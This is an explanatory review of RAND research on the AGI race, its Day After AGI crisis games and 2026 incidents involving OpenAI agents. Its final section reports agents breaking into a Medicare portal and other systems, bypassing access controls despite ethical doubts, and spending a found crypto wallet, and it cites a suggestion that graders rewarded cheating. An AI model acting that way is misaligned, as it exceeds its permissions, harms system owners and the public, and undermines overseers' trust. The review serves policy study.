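Pavel and colleagues call centralization crucial in determining the outcome. Their scenarios can't establish that, because all four outcomes occur under both centralized and decentralized development. They chose extreme cases over probable ones, and they acknowledge that their interviewees were mostly AI experts, who may have overemphasized technology relative to other factors. The report is more useful for testing plans that assume a single future.

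### Where the United States and China might cooperate

That August, RAND researchers Chase and Marcellino applied Mitre and Predd's five problems to US-China relations, asking where the two governments have reasons to compete or cooperate. They concluded that "at least some degree of cooperation" would probably help both avoid bad outcomes, according to a RAND newsletter. They did not expect cooperation to happen without deliberate diplomacy.

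The case for cooperation is strongest on the problems of nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction and AI systems beyond human control, since neither government gains from them. Both governments also have an interest in avoiding a war that starts by mistake. Cooperation on wonder weapons and shifts in power is much harder, because an advantage for one country is a loss for the other. Even on the easier problems, a government that shares its methods for controlling AI may help its rival build more capable systems.

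### The volume on the AGI race

Mitre contributed most directly to RAND's research on the race as an editor. In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Mitre edited it with Predd, Natalia Henry, Emma Borden and Michael Horowitz, whose work on the spread of military technology he had cited to senators. Two months earlier, Mitre and Colin Kahl had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and China were running five different AI races.

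The editors let contributors define AGI and the race for themselves, so some of the disagreements may be partly about definitions. The sharpest disagreement is about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments don't know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security, as he says AI companies already do. He forecast that by 2027 AI could do most economically valuable work on a computer and would make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier.

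Kreps's argument requires the race to be both fast and open. The editors doubt that it can be both, and ask whether competition would make transparency less likely. It probably would, since a government that fears theft or sabotage has good reason to hide its progress. A faster race might then shorten the period of uncertainty but make it more dangerous.

In his chapter on nuclear weapons, James Fearon argues that AGI won't enable any country to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single attack. The attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, keep systems off networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.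 Fearon is more worried about small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction and about campaigns to turn societies against themselves.

Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics of MAIM, shares Mitre's concern that a mistaken belief about a rival's progress could provoke an attack. He describes three ways to prevent such an attack: making AI facilities hard to damage, threatening retaliation, and offering rewards such as shared technology. Retaliation is difficult when the attack is covert, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

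Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control could help. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, unlike nuclear facilities, which inspectors can recognize, so checking compliance would expose a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable through watermarks, separate hardware or specific safety protocols. Companies would join to win government business and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The editors call the idea powerful and novel. But watermarks on declared military systems would do little to reveal a country's secret military use of civilian ones.

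### Strategies for an uncertain race

Matan Chorev and Predd had already argued for preparation in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a Foreign Affairs article that RAND posted in July 2025. They pointed out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset a president's foreign policy. Officials could see many of the underlying trends in advance but mostly failed to plan for the worst results. Chorev and Predd did not choose among the competing AI strategies. They suggested that some ideas that now look infeasible would later seem obvious.

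In March 2026, after Mitre had become chief research officer, Predd, Baker and colleagues published *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), an attempt to reconcile the opposing camps. They argued that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability among competing powers to make that possible. Agreeing that both are needed doesn't settle which to pursue first. Three weeks later, Fudan University in China published a summary of the same title (2026).

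Frelinger and Mueller (2026) offered a more definite plan that April in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They consider an all-out race dangerous if countries expect the winner to gain a lasting, overwhelming advantage. They want the United States to develop defenses against rivals' fast-changing AI weapons and make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. It is appealing because the preparations would be useful however AGI arrives, although a rival might mistake some of them for preparations to attack.

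Jackson (2026) made a related argument in July in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, comparing the competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that copes well with accidents could therefore beat one with slightly better models.

### Where RAND authors contradict one another

RAND's authors disagree most clearly about how suddenly AGI could change the balance of power. Pavel and colleagues tell policymakers to prepare for a "moment of AGI takeoff", and Mitre and Predd put wonder weapons first on their list of problems. Mazarr thinks the danger of weapons that disarm other nations is "not so great" and expects no single threshold. Frelinger and Mueller recommend measures for either case rather than taking a side.

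They also disagree about how likely cooperation is. RAND researchers have compared the AGI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. The researchers thanked Mitre, among other colleagues, in this study.

In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root applied the game to sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States and China each gain 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both commit sabotage. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each does better by committing sabotage whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so both choose it and end up with 1 instead of 3. In Root's model, too, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant result.

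Repetition makes cooperation easier in most such games. With the points above, two countries that expect to keep playing can sustain cooperation if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one, because cheating now means losing cooperation later. Root found that repetition instead strengthened the incentives to compete, as did wonder weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes. One plausible reason is that a country that wins a decisive advantage no longer has to fear its rival's response in later rounds.

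Mazarr's plan depends on no breakthrough being decisive. In that case, both countries have to live with the consequences of sabotage, and promises of restraint have some chance of lasting. Root's result is a serious warning for anyone who expects AGI to produce a sudden winner, but a model of this kind can't show whether AGI will do that.

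## The Day After AGI crisis games, 2025 to 2026

RAND's Day After AGI games give people practice at making decisions with incomplete information, as a handful of officials would have to do in a real emergency. Root's model, by contrast, treats each country as a single calculating player. The games began while Mitre ran the division, and they fit his advice to senators to prepare for contingencies. Predd and other colleagues wrote the reports on the games.

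### Why RAND turned to games

The case for the games rests on an argument in Predd's 2025 working paper, *Riding the Coming Wave*, which calls for contingency plans for AGI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) build on it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They argue that AGI's effects could be very large but nobody can predict what form they will take, so the US government will probably make policy mostly in response to crises rather than in advance. The government can still prepare by working out beforehand what it would need in such a crisis.

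Researchers therefore use the games to learn what officials would be trying to find out, what capabilities they would wish they had, and which plans, or "playbooks", they would wish someone had already written. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes a common finding of the center's research, that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it starts.

Predd's argument doesn't require giving up on preventing a crisis, though expecting one could become an excuse for doing so. Other advocates of contingency planning want both preparation and prevention. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended contingency plans that would let the government act faster, stronger protections for AI whistleblowers, and a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate.

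### How a game works

RAND adapted the format from its older Day After exercises. A game lasts two hours and needs no preparation, which makes it easier for busy officials to attend. The 10 to 16 participants usually play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, while a facilitator plays the national security advisor. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

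In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis. The players ask questions, discuss what the government should try to achieve, and debate options that their fictional staffs have prepared. In the second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their earlier advice. Some groups also work backward to consider what could have prevented the crisis.

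The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that politics, technology and known vulnerabilities are otherwise much as they are today.

Notetakers record what the players say they need. They also record needs that the discussion only implies, so some of the results depend on the notetakers' judgment. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and publish an after-action report.

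By October 2025 RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, one of the researchers. He put the total at more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per game.

### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. The scenario opens after a huge cyberattack has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and no one knows who is responsible.

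In all four games, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI agent acting on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agent could spread.

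The players saw that these responses were incompatible, so they looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening cyberdefenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Fearing further attacks, they leaned toward more aggressive choices, even disruptive ones.

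A week later in the scenario, the government confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. At this point, players in every game said that cooperation with China was vital, and they wished the two governments had set up a back channel in advance. An administration that had spent the week mobilizing around Taiwan would have had great trouble getting that cooperation.

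The players also wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In the two games that discussed the public's role, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some compared this to civil defense, while others feared people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

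Smith and colleagues drew three priorities from the discussions:

- **Rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks.** The government would need to trace an attack, judge whether it was deliberate, and find countermeasures. Players noted that most AI talent works in the private sector, so this might require a partnership with AI companies. The government would also depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the agents were doing.
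- **Infrastructure that can survive an attack.** Players wanted backups for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems too, so officials would need another way to talk to one another.
- **A detailed response plan.** This would cover finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down. Players doubted that the government could do so at present, partly because private companies own the machines and many robots come from abroad. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into products, which raised concerns about security and civil rights.

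Backup systems and a response plan would help after any large cyberattack, including one by people. That makes them easier to justify to someone who doubts that AGI is coming, but it also means the games' support for them isn't specific to AI. The need to analyze an AI model quickly enough to trace or stop it is more specific to AI.

### Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the economic games

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the series, was based on six games. Players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support. OpenAI's September 2026 statement about Astra resembled the fictional company's claim to have crossed that threshold.

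Players had to judge whether the technical claims were true. How much time they thought they had to act depended on how they defined AGI. Many recommended investing in the company and relaxing energy regulations. Some proposed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed most sharply about China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. RAND's own authors disagree along similar lines, and the games didn't settle the matter. Predd and colleagues do show that the choice depends on whether players expect AGI to give its first owner a lasting advantage. Players who expected this favored faster action, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures, and some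 accepted a less stable relationship with China as a consequence.

RAND published a report on a Cyber Surprise scenario in March 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen, et al., 2026) followed in April and covered ten games with 119 participants. In that scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. They disagreed over whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats or only makes existing ones worse. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Early warning is attractive partly because it would help whichever side is right in these debates, and would also help in a natural pandemic.

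The largest set of results concerns economic and social disruption. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) draws on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The researchers concluded that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

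That conclusion needs some caution because the researchers wrote the scenarios to depict severe disruption. The players' agreement is good evidence that they found current programs inadequate for the crisis they were given, but much weaker evidence that such a crisis will happen.

### What the games can show

The same problem affects Robot Insurgency. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the agents, but the designers had already decided that the agents would spread worldwide. The designers also wrote the second turn in advance, so players could recommend a plan but couldn't find out whether it would work.

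RAND also chose the players. For Robot Insurgency, it first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from other national security agencies, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND experts. Such a group probably takes AI risk more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

Although the games had a cabinet setting, 33 of the 50 participants across the four games were analysts from RAND or other research organizations. One game consisted entirely of current and former officials. Another had 11 analysts, nine of them junior, and one current or former government staff member. Smith and colleagues report the findings for the four groups together, so a reader can't tell whether the former officials wanted different things from the analysts.

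None of these reports describes a comparison group. RAND could give similar players the same cyberattack with a human culprit in the second turn, to see which of their requests had to do with AI. It could also ask officials for their priorities after an ordinary briefing, to learn what the game added.

The researchers are fairly open about these limits. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and say RAND must run each scenario enough times before it can judge which policies are best. They plan to give some future players the tools earlier players asked for, such as rapid attribution of an attack. Researchers could then compare the decisions of groups with and without a tool, which would make the games more like an experiment.

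RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations. The reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and the two economic scenarios cover 46 games, less than a quarter of the total even if "hundreds" means only 200. The other games may have been useful training for participants, but they add little to the public evidence, and more games won't help outsiders much unless RAND publishes the results.

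The most convincing finding is that a Chinese attack and an escaped AI agent call for opposite policies toward China. Anyone can check that reasoning, however many games were played. Games are good for discovering such conflicts, but they can't reliably measure how often officials would respond wrongly.

### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

Real AI agents broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, about a year after RAND ran Robot Insurgency. The best-known case was the July hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI later set up a public page for such incidents, which listed 19 by October 16, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had often learned of them months later. Reuters exposed one that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German wiki forum,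 according to MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

The breach of an Australian Medicare portal is the most useful comparison with the game, because the government later released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from them. Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get nonpublic data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics service and retrieved public and nonpublic files.

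OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. It told Australia on September 10 by emailing an address that collects security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent viewed patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

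Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The dates support him, since OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and the news reached his office nine days later.

RAND's players had correctly seen how much a government would depend on private companies for information, and had wanted ways to coordinate with them at short notice. In Australia, even a named contact and telephone number would probably have saved several days.

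But the game began with an attack that everyone could see, and the players had to work out who had done it. The Australian government, by contrast, didn't know about the intrusion until the culprit's developer told it, so better attribution would have made little difference. Attribution might have mattered if Services Australia had noticed the intrusion in June and had to guess whether a foreign government was behind it.

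The agents also differed from those in the game, whose motives no one could discover. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to finish tasks that people had given them, and some left written reasoning that investigators could read. One downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting around its access controls, although it had questioned several times whether this was ethical. Another spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned."

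Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" for such cases because it makes software sound human and obscures other important issues. The objection is reasonable for the Medicare breach. The agent broke into a system without permission, but there is no sign that it resisted being stopped, so the breach falls short of the loss of control that worries Mitre. The breach is still a serious failure, because an agent can do damage without having goals of its own.

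The remedies also differed. The players had concentrated on shutting down infected machines, protecting infrastructure and fighting back, while OpenAI blocked its models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, tightened security and extended its monitoring. Forlini reports a suggestion by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that automated graders may have rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which would make agents more likely to cheat again. A cabinet would have even less influence over that cause.

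In *Out of Bounds*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Mehta (2026) blames the Hugging Face incident on weak security at AI companies and gaps in regulation. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), had already put more of the responsibility on developers. It recommended that they prepare rapid, flexible ways to contain their systems and build validated safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. For incidents like those of 2026, that advice was more useful than most of what came out of Robot Insurgency.

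Australia's response fits Predd's expectation that governments will make AI policy through crises. The breach led to a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and it strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. The breach caused no known harm to patients and was far smaller than any crisis in RAND's games.
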